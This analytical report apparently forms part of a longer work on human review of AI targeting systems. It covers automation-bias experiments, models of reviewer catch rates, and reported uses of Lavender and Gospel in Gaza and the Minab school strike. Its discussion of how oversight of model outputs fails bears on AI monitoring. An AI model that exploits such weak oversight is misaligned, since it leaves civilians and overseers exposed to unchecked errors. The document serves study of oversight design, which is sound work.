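Nobody has published the share of a model's wrong nominations that military reviewers catch in real operations. Most of the available evidence comes from experiments that gave civilians, cadets or service members machine advice that was sometimes wrong. Their results vary widely. In one online experiment, people changed their answer about two-thirds of the time when random advice contradicted it. In an easier task, cadets at the US Military Academy followed wrong advice about 8% of the time.

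### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer can catch an error only if she has information that could reveal it. Suppose a model has scored the two-storey building at 80 out of 100. An analyst who sees only the score and the night traffic behind it cannot tell whether the building is a command post or a repair shop. She needs something the model did not use, such as an informant's description, business records or a newer photograph. Villar, in *Beyond Anthropic’s Red Line*, argues that people who approve target profiles generated by a system lack the knowledge of the circumstances that a legal judgement requires. Villar attributes this to how such systems work, but it also depends on the organisation, because a force can give its reviewers the underlying reports and access to other sources.

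The reviewer also needs time. Reviewers of Lavender's nominations in Gaza reportedly took twenty seconds a name. At that rate, one person could go through the earlier list of 36,700 names in about 204 hours. At thirty minutes a name, the list would take 18,350 hours, or about 92 days for 20 people each working ten hours a day. To do the longer check, a staff has to nominate fewer targets or find many more reviewers.

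A competent reviewer knows both the subject and the model's weaknesses. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told a congressional hearing in September 2026 that small changes in a statistical system's input can produce very different outputs. According to Military Times, he asked for specialised training for people who work with targeting and intelligence systems.

Finally, a refusal must stop the nomination, and the reviewer must be able to refuse without penalty. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the same hearing that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) adopts four conditions for effective oversight from Sterz and colleagues: sufficient knowledge, the power to intervene, self-control and fitting intentions. Fatigue or threats can weaken self-control,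 and poor working conditions can reduce motivation. A reviewer whose commander counts approved targets as output and questions every rejection has a strong reason not to refuse, even if she formally can.

### What one review does to the list

In the earlier example, where 3% of the population are members of the armed group, the model's list has 27,000 members and 9,700 civilians. If reviewers reject half of the civilians and keep every member, 4,850 of the remaining 31,850 names are civilians, and the civilian share of the list falls from 26% to 15%. In the region where only 0.3% of people are members, the same review leaves 4,985 civilians and 2,700 members, so 65% of the list is still civilians.

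Reviewers would have to catch about 85% of the civilians on the first list to get it down to 5% wrong, and about 97% to get it down to 1%.

These figures assume that reviewers never reject a real member. The general formula allows for both kinds of rejection:

share wrong after review = F × (1 − c) / (F × (1 − c) + T × (1 − r))

Here *F* is the number of false nominations, *T* the number of true ones, *c* the share of false nominations that reviewers reject and *r* the share of true ones they reject. If *c* and *r* are equal, the review does not change the share of the list that is wrong. Reviewers who threw out half of all names at random would remove 4,850 civilians and 13,500 members, and 26% of the remaining list would still be wrong. A military would therefore have to show that its reviewers reject civilians much more often than members, because a high rejection rate alone does not show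 that the review works.

### Several reviewers and one faulty record

Several people usually review a planned target, including an analyst, a lawyer and a commander. If three reviewers each independently catch half of the errors that reach them, the number of civilians wrongly listed falls from 9,700 to 4,850, then to 2,425 and then to about 1,210, which is 4% of the final list.

Independence here means that a reviewer is equally likely to catch an error whether or not the previous reviewer missed it. People who read the same file are rarely independent in this sense. Suppose a database lists the building as a command post, but the armed group left two years ago and a mechanic moved in. The intelligence officer checks the nomination against the database, the lawyer applies the law to the facts in the folder, and the commander hears a summary of both. All three may work carefully and still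 miss the error because they rely on the record that contains it. The review stages before the Minab strike reportedly failed in this way.

Let *s* be the share of errors that no one can detect from the common record, and let each reviewer catch a share *c* of the other errors. After *n* reviewers, the share of errors that remains is

s + (1 − s) × (1 − c)ⁿ

Adding reviewers shrinks only the second term, so the total never falls below *s*. The table applies the formula to the 9,700 civilians, assuming that each reviewer catches half of the detectable errors and wrongly rejects nobody. The percentages are the share of the whole list that is still wrong.

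| Number of reviewers | No errors hidden by the record | Half of errors hidden | 95% of errors hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,850 civilians left (15%) | 7,275 (21%) | 9,458 (26%) |
| 3 | 1,213 (4%) | 5,456 (17%) | 9,276 (26%) |
| 10 | 9 (under 0.1%) | 4,855 (15%) | 9,215 (25%) |

When 95% of the errors can't be detected from the record, ten reviewers together remove fewer than 500 of the 9,700 civilians. A reviewer who phones someone in the street or orders a new photograph could catch errors that all ten would miss.

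Extra reviewers also wrongly reject more members, even when the reviewers are independent. If each of three reviewers wrongly rejects 10% of the members, the number of members on the list falls from 27,000 to 19,683.

### Experiments with unreliable advice

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked people to play the operator of an armed drone. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they could change it before deciding whether to fire a missile.

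The researchers ran the experiment with 135 people in a laboratory and then with 423 people online. When the robot disagreed, the laboratory participants reversed their answer 58.3% of the time and the online participants 67.3% of the time. The laboratory group's first answers were right in 72.1% of rounds, but the group's accuracy was 53.8% after the robot disagreed. The online group's accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%. Giving the robot a human-like manner made little difference. Online participants reversed 67.9% of their answers when a talking, gesturing humanoid disagreed and 65.1% when a plain machine displayed its answer in a text box.

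The robot had told participants that it could be wrong, and nobody told them during the task whether their answers were right, so they had no evidence that it was better at the task than they were, which would have been a good reason to defer to it. The online group nevertheless rated the robot's ability at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. In the laboratory, those who deferred to the robot had been less confident in their first answer (49% on average) than those who kept theirs (66%). If analysts behave in the same way, they will defer most in ambiguous cases, where an independent check matters most.

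The task leaves out an important part of real review, the chance to look at the images again. Participants relied on a brief memory of the marked images, while an analyst can often reopen a file or ask for more evidence. Holbrook and colleagues say they wanted to create a sense of grave stakes, not to model how militaries identify targets.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment with a much larger sample and a task closer to military recognition. The participants were 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. They had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds they then received a suggestion, said to come from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the suggestion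 was correct.

People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the predicted rate was 20% for people who knew the least about AI, 25% for those who knew some and 16% for those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it.

These rates include changes that followed correct advice, so they are not error rates. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, which is close to guessing, and someone who is guessing loses little by taking advice. The survey is therefore better evidence of who is open to machine advice than of how many machine errors a skilled person would miss.

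People who agree with a wrong machine might have made the same mistake without it. Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, asked 295 online participants whether each of 80 faces was real or synthetic, and gave them guidance that was wrong for half of the faces. Participants with AI guidance agreed with it on 30.5 of the 40 faces where it was right and on 17.9 of the 40 where it was wrong. In an earlier study, people without guidance judged about 67% of such faces correctly, which implies about 13 errors in 40. By that comparison, wrong guidance caused about five additional errors and correct guidance prevented about four. Overall accuracy was 66%, almost the same as without guidance, and guidance attributed to humans had a similar effect.

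### Cadets and serving personnel

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the aircraft task in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. In the easier rounds, the cadets switched to a wrong AI suggestion in 3.9% of all trials with AI advice, and the civilians did so in 9.0%. Counting only trials where the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, AI background and attitudes to AI.

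Both estimates probably understate deference, because they appear to include trials in which the participant had already given the same wrong answer as the advice and so could not switch to it. The easier rounds also always showed enough of the aircraft to determine the answer, so the experiment tested whether people use independent evidence that is in front of them. Most cadets did, but the experiment cannot show what they would do with a target folder that contains no such evidence.

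Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain the difference between the cadets and the civilians, but they did not test this. The civilians came from nine countries and took part in 2022, before chatbots became widespread. The cadets also got 77% of practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the civilians. Statistical adjustment may not fully account for these differences between the groups.

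Cadets can also be receptive to advice on moral questions. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked with a robot or a human adviser for three months, then chose among five ways of dividing deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imagined war. After their adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 30 changed their choice. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again. The robot and the human had nearly the same influence. The study concerned values rather than identification, and since every cadet received advice, some may have changed their answer because the researchers asked again.

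An experiment at the Naval Health Research Center in San Diego came closer to operational work. Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, analysed data from 36 active-duty personnel trained to look for threats on the seabed. The personnel searched sonar images in four sessions over about 24 hours without sleep. In three sessions, software circled possible targets. Its false-alarm and miss rates, which are secret, resembled those of systems in service.

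With the software's help, the operators' detection accuracy held steady as they grew tired, but their confidence became a less reliable sign of whether they were right, and they trusted the software less. The navy uses operators' confidence ratings to help decide what to send to confirm or neutralise an object. All participants did their session without software while still alert, so the study cannot show whether the software protected them from the effects of fatigue. Objects on the seabed also don't raise the questions of identity and civilian status that a person or a house does.

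### What the experiments cannot show

Horowitz and Kahn defended their use of the general public by arguing that ordinary people and military personnel should perform similarly on the aircraft task. The later results from West Point weaken that argument. They do not establish how experienced analysts behave, because cadets have not yet served as officers and may be more careful in a short survey than an analyst near the end of a long shift.

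Laboratory advice is also wrong far more often than advice from a system a military would keep. The experiments could therefore overestimate the share of errors that reviewers catch, because people have more reason to stop checking a model that has been right for weeks. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when an aid was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

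Other differences between these experiments and real targeting could change the result in either direction. An analyst may have hours and several sources, whereas a participant had seconds and one picture, but the analyst may also have a superior waiting for the list. All these experiments measured individual decisions, but targeting is done by a staff. Kahn and colleagues point out that an organisation's standing procedures could require people to trust a model more than its accuracy warrants, which would cause errors even if no individual was biased. They propose experiments with teams to test this.

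### The Patriot shootdowns

Over-reliance on automation contributed to combat deaths before modern machine learning. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 in separate accidents, killing three aircrew. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in its "identification friend or foe" system, which is supposed to distinguish friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. In their account, an error in an automated decision aid started a chain of human and machine failures. Established practice favoured the automated settings, which made the error more likely to lead to a launch.

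A unit's normal procedure matters for the design of review. If the procedure is to accept the automated setting, a crew member needs a reason to intervene but not to let the engagement continue. Better individual judgement helps only if the procedure allows crew members to use it.

The two accidents show that people can fail to stop a wrong classification, but they cannot provide a rate because they do not show how often Patriot crews correctly overruled the system or correctly relied on it. Air defence also allows much less time than a planned attack on a building, so the 2003 failures are closer to dynamic targeting than to the review of a target list.

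### Errors that people make without the model

In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, a US warship, made the opposite mistake when they shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output. Researchers call this tendency to reject useful machine advice "algorithm aversion".

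People with technical training can also distrust AI recommendations. In *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment*, 57 master's students in computer science assessed recommendations about cyber threats and tended to disagree when the recommendation came from an AI. Lushenko (2024), in *Trust but verify*, reported that US service members generally questioned the merits of teaming with AI in an imagined war. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, describes an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which found that their trust depended on the system's purpose, precision, human control and oversight. He takes this as evidence against the claim that service members defer uncritically to machines. Both of Lushenko's publications concern attitudes, however, and an officer who expresses caution in a survey may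 still accept most of what appears on a screen.

People can also learn to distrust a machine from its mistakes. Smith and colleagues review research in which operators of a simulated drone complied less with alerts when many were false. In another experiment, users lost trust in an aid that made errors on easy targets, even though it performed perfectly on difficult ones. Analysts who have seen a model label a bus as a missile launcher may ignore its next warning, even if it is correct.

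Kahn and colleagues report that cadets and civilians both rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure does not settle how common such distrust is. The 236 cadets had five easy rounds each, and four of the nine experimental conditions included AI advice, so one would expect about 524 trials with AI advice. They count 516, so the total seems to include trials in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right, received correct advice and kept her answer would then count as having rejected it.

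Human error without a model is easier to establish. The drone-game participants were wrong in 28% to 35% of rounds before the robot gave advice, and in the 2024 Maven tests, analysts misidentified about 16% of objects. Models can sometimes correct such errors. According to Military Times, Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told the September hearing that AI can help verify intelligence and detect changes in imagery. A model that compares every site on a target list with last week's photographs might detect a new playground that no analyst had time to look for.

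*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* offers a parallel from radiology. Trainee radiologists assessed mammograms before and after seeing an AI's output. Some changed their classification because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and others because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was greater trust in the AI.

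A less attentive reviewer with a better model may also produce a better list than an alert reviewer with a poor one. Suppose a new model nominates the same 27,000 members but only 3,000 civilians, and reviewers who have come to trust it catch just 20% of the civilians. Civilians then make up 8% of the final list, compared with 15% for the old model and reviewers who caught half of its errors. Automation bias reduces the benefit of the better model in this example but does not cancel it. A force has to measure the model and the reviewers together to know whether the same is true of its own system.

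### Designing a better review

Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs encourage users to think critically about a model's output and check it independently. Explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. None of the experiments described above tested a remedy in military targeting, so the case for each remedy rests on related evidence and on reasoning about how it would work.

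Having reviewers judge the evidence before they see the model's score may do little to prevent deference, but it lets a supervisor see who changed their mind after the score appeared. Holbrook and colleagues suggest a period of deliberation before the advice appears, or advice only on request, and cite an experiment in which such measures reduced overtrust in a meal-planning task. Yet their own participants committed to an answer before the robot spoke, and most still changed it when the robot disagreed.

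The method is harder to apply when a model has selected the names. A reviewer who knows that every file she receives is a nomination already knows how the model classified each person, even if the software hides the score. To prevent this, the staff would have to mix in files that the model had not nominated.

Some of the added files could be test cases with known answers, such as people confirmed by investigators to be civilians. Airports use a similar method when they project fictional weapons onto the X-ray images that screeners examine. If reviewers reject 100 of 200 planted civilian files, their catch rate for such cases is about 50%, with a margin of error of seven percentage points. Planted cases might also keep reviewers alert when a model is accurate and there are few errors to find. Smith and colleagues cite research showing that people end a visual search too early when targets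 are rare.

The result covers only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. If every test file contains a visible contradiction, a good score doesn't show how reviewers would handle a consistent file built on an outdated record. The staff must also make sure no planted name can reach the people who plan strikes.

Requiring reviewers to write reasons can help if the questions are specific. "Which source, independent of the nomination, did you check, and what is its date?" is harder to answer without thinking than "Do you concur?". Both approvals and refusals should require written reasons, because a tired reviewer has an incentive to approve if only refusals need a paragraph. But people under pressure can paste the same reason into many files, so someone has to sample the answers and check them against the sources.

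A force could also run a second model that searches for disqualifying evidence, such as a school's website, a new wall between two buildings or a phone that has a new user. If it flagged 80% of the 9,700 civilians and 5% of the 27,000 members, reviewers would have 9,110 files to examine closely, about a quarter of the list. If they resolved every flagged file correctly, 1,940 civilians would remain, making up 6.7% of the shortened list.

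This works only to the extent that the second model uses different data. If it consults the same outdated database, it has the same hidden errors as the other reviewers, however different its software is. The second model can also lead to what psychologists call errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. Reviewers may begin to treat the 27,590 unflagged files as cleared, although the second model has merely found nothing against them. The aircraft experiments could not measure such errors, because participants always received advice before they had a chance to correct an answer.

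## How were Lavender and Gospel used in Gaza?

On 7 October 2023, fighters led by Hamas, the Islamist movement that ruled Gaza, killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel and abducted about 240. In the war that followed, Israel bombed Gaza at a much higher rate than in its earlier campaigns there. Intelligence officers who took part later told journalists that a model called Lavender had marked tens of thousands of people as targets, and that reviewers took only about twenty seconds over each name. The Israeli military rejects much of this account.

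### Three systems

Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings and other sites as targets. According to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023), the Israeli military announced in a blog post on 2 November 2023 that its Directorate of Targets was using Gospel to produce targets rapidly. The Jerusalem Post, summarising a Washington Post investigation of December 2024, reports that the algorithms search intercepted communications, satellite footage and social networks for tunnels, rockets and other military targets. An analyst vets the results, and a senior officer adds the approved ones to a "target bank".

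*‘A mass assassination factory’*, a November 2023 investigation by +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, quoted intelligence sources who said Gospel also recommended attacks on the homes of suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group.

The same two outlets revealed Lavender in April 2024, in +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024). According to that article, the model learns the characteristics of known members of the two groups' military wings and rates almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to be members. Three people familiar with the systems told the Washington Post that a score could rise if someone was in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or frequently changed address and phone number. The UN counted 1.7 million displaced people by the end of November 2023, and many of them could have received higher scores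 just because they had moved, unless the developers corrected for this.

"Where's Daddy?" is one of several programs that track listed people. It alerts a targeting officer when one of them enters his family's home.

According to the officers, Lavender supplied a name, an officer checked it briefly, and a tracking program reported when the person was home. Staff then chose a bomb and estimated how many civilians it would kill. The Washington Post reported that Lavender's scores and the results of other algorithms fed into Gospel, where analysts could query them. These accounts could both be accurate, because Gospel needs some source of suspects to propose the homes of suspected militants.

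### The officers' account

The April 2024 article relies on six unnamed intelligence officers who served in the war and were directly involved in using AI to generate targets. The magazine shared their accounts with the Guardian (Fortune, 2024), so the Guardian's coverage is not independent confirmation. The officers knew their own orders and their own units' work, but they may not have known what other units did, or what lawyers and commanders did with a target afterwards.

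Before the war, according to these officers, the military bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders. Staff first had to cross-check the evidence of a person's rank, find his home and find out when he was there. After 7 October the military made every member of Hamas's military wing a target. Israel had not routinely tracked the junior members, so the staff didn't know who most of them were.

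Four of the officers said that Lavender marked about 37,000 people, most of them junior. A senior officer, whom the magazine calls B., said this was the peak number and that it depended on where the staff set the threshold. The number of them who were attacked is unknown. By 10 November the military had struck 15,000 targets of all kinds, so it had probably not yet attacked most of the 37,000.

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had nominated and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The military then let officers adopt the list without examining the raw intelligence or asking why the model had selected someone. For junior members, the only identity check left was confirming that the target was a man, because the armed wings have no women. B. said he spent about twenty seconds on each target and did dozens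 a day.

Fifty such checks would take 17 minutes, so B. had time for longer checks unless other duties filled the day. Another officer defended the short check because he thought only senior commanders were worth an analyst's time. The check could catch a woman the model had marked by mistake, but not a civilian man. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a member had given his phone to a son, a brother or another man.

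Two officers said the military accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior target. B. recalled a limit of 15 in the first week, then five, then a higher number again. The officers said the military several times expected a strike on a battalion or brigade commander to kill more than 100 civilians and approved it. One source put the number at about 300 for an attack on 17 October on Ayman Nofal, who commanded Hamas's Central Gaza Brigade. For comparison, the magazine cites Peter Gersten, a US general in the campaign against Islamic State, who said the US limit was typically zero for a low-level commander and 30 for Osama bin Laden.

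According to the article, which Green Social Thought reposted, software estimated the number of civilians in a house by taking the number of residents before the war and reducing it by the share of the neighbourhood that had evacuated. A house with ten residents in a half-empty neighbourhood therefore counted as five people. One officer said the military had bombed a house without knowing that several families were hiding in it.

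Such a method can be right on average but wrong for the houses that the military bombs. Suppose 100 houses have ten residents each and half of the families leave. The program would estimate five people in every house, although 50 houses hold ten and 50 are empty. A tracking alert can come only from an occupied house, so each strike that follows an alert would endanger ten people, twice the estimate.

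The alert could also be out of date. One officer described a target who was home at 8 p.m. but had moved elsewhere with his family by the time the air force bombed the building at 3 a.m. Two other families with children were inside. The officers said that for junior targets, the military stopped checking after a strike whether the target had died and how many civilians had been killed. It therefore lost its main opportunity to discover such mistakes.

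### What the 10% error measured

The sample check is more useful evidence than the accuracy figures for Maven or SKYNET because it measured the share of the model's nominations that were wrong. If 10% of the 37,000 names were wrong, the list held about 3,700 people who were not members, or only about 0.16% of Gaza's population. For a sample of 300, the margin of error would be about 3.4 percentage points either way, which would put the number of non-members between about 2,400 and 5,000.

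The definition of a Hamas member could matter more than the margin of error. +972 Magazine describes the check as a test of affiliation with Hamas, but it also reports that 10% of the targets were not in Hamas's military wing. Affiliation is a broader standard, because Hamas also ran a government with police and civil defence workers, who are generally civilians under the law. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said its training data included employees of Hamas's Internal Security Ministry. If a fifth of the 90% who passed the check had purely civilian jobs, 28% of the people on the list would have been civilians.

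The check also applied only to the threshold in use at the time. B. said that on days without enough targets, his unit attacked people with lower scores, so the error rate on those days was probably above 10%.

The published numbers give another reason to doubt that 90% of the longest list was correct. That would mean 33,300 real members, while Israel estimated that Hamas had about 30,000 members in Gaza. Islamic Jihad's members could make up the difference, but Lavender would then have had to find nearly every member of both groups. More likely, the staff used a broader definition of membership or the error rate on this list was above 10%.

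Nobody has said publicly whether the checkers could see the scores or whether they used evidence independent of the files used to train the model.

### The military's reply

In April 2024, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) told the Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources. The IDF (2024) gave a fuller account that June in *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (updated October 2026). According to the IDF, an analyst always identifies the target, an authorised intelligence officer approves it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. It also says that Gospel suggests objects for the analyst to research, and that neither tool may be the sole basis for identifying a target. The IDF argues that the tools reduce errors by giving analysts easier access to relevant intelligence.

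| Question | The six officers | The military | Can both be true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided on a strike? | People did, often as a formality | A commander did | Yes |
| Was Lavender's output a kill list? | Officers treated its names as targets | It is not a list of operatives cleared for attack | Yes, if clearance was nearly automatic |
| Does the military use AI to estimate who is a militant? | Yes, with a score from 1 to 100 | No | No |
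| Did analysts examine each target independently? | For junior targets, they checked only the sex | Its directives require an independent examination | Only if practice departed from the directives |
| Did commanders weigh civilian harm case by case? | They applied a fixed limit to all junior targets | They assessed each strike individually | In part |
| Which bombs did the air force use? | Unguided ones for junior targets | Guided ones in a clear majority of strikes | Yes |

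The evidence supports the officers' account of scoring. In 2023 a colonel who led the data science and AI centre of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, lectured at Tel Aviv University about a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. According to +972 Magazine, which obtained footage and slides, he said his unit ranked the results and set a threshold, and he stressed that people make the final decisions. The magazine does not quote him naming Lavender, so Lavender may be a database and another program may calculate the scores. But the lecture contradicts the military's broader denial that it uses any AI system to predict who is a militant.

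The disagreement about independent checks is harder to resolve. The military cites its standing rules, which are evidence of what analysts should do. The officers say that the military itself approved the shortcut, which conflicts with its claim that the rules do not allow it. Both accounts could have been accurate if the officers had only described colleagues breaking the rules. The orders of October 2023 could settle the question, but the military has not published them. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) also finds the two accounts partly compatible, and notes that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

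The November 2023 investigation helps explain how both sides' accounts of civilian harm could describe the same procedure. Each target file contained an estimate of how many civilians a strike would kill. When commanders set the level at "Collateral Damage 5", staff could attack every target whose file listed five or fewer. The military could call this an individual assessment, since each house had its own number. But proportionality requires a commander to compare the expected harm with the advantage of that particular attack. A common limit permits the same number of civilian deaths for every junior fighter, whatever he was doing in the war.

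### The model's part and the commanders' part

Lavender ranked people, and its users chose the cutoff for selecting targets. B. said that superiors shouted at his unit to supply more targets, and that the unit lowered the threshold when it ran short. Staff also sometimes used a broader definition of a Hamas operative, which led the model to include police officers and civil defence workers. Another officer said he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had dropped.

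The casualty limit could affect the civilian death toll far more than the model's errors. Suppose the military attacks 1,000 junior targets, including 100 civilians whom the model marked by mistake, and accepts up to 15 other civilian deaths in each strike. Up to 15,100 civilians could die. If the model made no mistakes and all 1,000 targets were militants, the maximum would fall only to 15,000. Lowering the limit to five would reduce it to 5,100, even with the faulty model. The model's errors would still matter, because with a limit of 15, up to 1,600 people could die in strikes that had no military target.

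Commanders also chose how fast to attack, though Gospel made a faster pace possible. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said the military used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, but its AI-based targets division produced 100 a day during an 11-day operation in 2021. In the first 35 days of the 2023 war, the military attacked about 430 targets a day, compared with about 136 a day in the 2021 operation and 103 to 122 a day in 2014.

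No public source gives Gospel's share of these targets. The military bombed 2,687 targets in the first five days and classed 1,329 of them as "power targets", a category that includes high-rises and public buildings. Intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that attacks on power targets aimed to make civilians put pressure on Hamas, while the air force's chief of staff said that every attack had a legitimate military target. About half of the early targets therefore belonged to a category that the military had used publicly since 2014, before the reported use of Gospel.

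The military also bombed family homes before it had Lavender. In the 2014 war, 606 of the Palestinians killed, about a quarter of all civilian deaths, belonged to families whose homes the military had bombed. But to attack junior members at home on the scale the officers describe, the military needed thousands of names and addresses, which analysts could not have compiled by hand in a few weeks. According to a Washington Post report quoted by All Israel News, some people see automation as a cause of the higher casualty limits, because it became easy to generate large numbers of low-level targets. In the officers' account, the military first decided to target every member, then turned to Lavender to carry out that decision. The supply of names may then have made it easier to continue. One officer said that calling off a strike hardly mattered, because another 36,000 targets were waiting.

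B. trusted the model, a statistical mechanism, more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and he said that everyone there had lost someone on 7 October. Grief may well lead an analyst to mistake civilians for militants. The model could reduce the influence of emotion only on the choice of names. People set the casualty limits, and several officers described a desire for revenge in how they did so.

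### What later reporting added

The strongest support for the reported casualty limits comes from a New York Times investigation of December 2024. According to Reuters' *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war* (2024), the newspaper found that immediately after the 7 October attack the military authorised mid-ranking officers to carry out strikes that put up to 20 civilians at risk. The order allowed them to attack ordinary fighters at home among relatives and neighbours. GDN Online reports that the Times interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, over 25 of whom had helped to choose targets. Nukta notes that the Times also reported that the military used a "crude statistical model" to assess the risk to civilians, which fits the officers' description of the housing estimates.

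Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* describes how the newspaper used the group's records of 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people. The records show how often strikes had very high death tolls, but not which targets came from Lavender or how many deaths commanders expected.

+972 Magazine wrote that the military developed Lavender for the current war, but the Washington Post's sources dated it to 2020. The change in 2023 was apparently the decision to use it against junior members on a large scale. The Post also reported that senior officers disagreed about the quality of intelligence gathered by AI and whether the recommendations received enough scrutiny. According to NZ Herald's copy of the article, this dispute began years before the war. An internal audit had found that software for analysing intercepted calls could not recognise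 when "batikh", the word for watermelon, was code for a bomb. The military replied that its AI tools had made targeting more accurate and reduced collateral damage, but it has published no data that would let anyone check this.

In 2025, +972, Local Call and the Guardian reported on an internal Israeli intelligence database indicating that 83% of the people killed in Gaza were civilians. This figure covers the whole campaign, including strikes that did not involve Lavender, and counts relatives and neighbours who died beside a correctly identified fighter, so it is not Lavender's error rate.

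Outside researchers have not had access to the systems. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four digital tools the military used in Gaza rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. It acknowledged in a press release, *Gaza*, that it could not document when and where the military used them, or how far the military combined them with other intelligence. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence research institute RUSI, argues that the evidence suggests the military was more concerned with speed than with accuracy, but adds that nobody can fully judge the reported claims unless the military gives outsiders access to its systems.

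The six officers also disagree about dates. One said that the mass bombing of junior members happened only in the first week or two of the war. But approval to automatically adopt Lavender's list reportedly came about two weeks in, and another officer said that everyone on the list went into the tracking systems a few weeks later, as ground troops entered Gaza. If the first officer is right, most of these strikes happened before the sample check. The officers may have served in different units and seen different phases of the campaign.

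The number of people the military killed after a twenty-second check is therefore unknown. No official inquiry appears to have published findings about the sample check or the orders that followed it. Even the military's updated statement contains no figure for how many of the systems' suggestions its analysts rejected.

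## Why did the United States strike the school in Minab?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US campaign against Iran, American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The school stood on land that had once been part of a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the military force that reports to Iran's supreme leader. Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry say US intelligence still classified the site as a Guard facility. The error began with an intelligence record about a building, whereas the reported errors in Gaza often began with a model's estimate of who a person was.

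These officials, who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg, said they could share only part of what they knew. Their fullest account appears in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*. The inquiry's report was still unpublished in mid-October, and Pentagon officials planned to hold it until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. On 22 November, 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), partly relaying The Atlantic, reported that the causes had still not been named.

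The leaks about the inquiry matter more because another review apparently never took place. CNN's sources said that two phases of damage assessment confirmed US responsibility within a week, according to *Pentagon Yet to Launch Final Phase of Probe Into Deadly Strike* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The Pentagon never authorised the third phase, in which the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) would normally examine what led to the incident. Admiral Brad Cooper of US Central Command ordered the separate inquiry described to Bloomberg, which an Air Force general from outside the command led.

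### How a naval building became a school

*When Intelligence Fails*, Just Security's legal analysis of the strike, reports that between 2013 and 2016 Iranians fenced the building off from the naval base, removed watchtowers and opened three public entrances. They also painted a sports field on the asphalt and decorated the walls in blue and pink. In commercial satellite images Bloomberg examined, the dividing walls and separate entrances appear complete by 2017. An image from 2018 shows bright walls, a football pitch, rows for school assembly and play markings on the ground.

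The school also had its own website, and Stewart and Ali used archived copies of it in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150* to establish that the school was next to a Guard compound. Just Security considers the part of the block that the Guard's navy still used a lawful target. Planners therefore had to distinguish between individual buildings, and a general description of the block as "naval" was not enough to do that.

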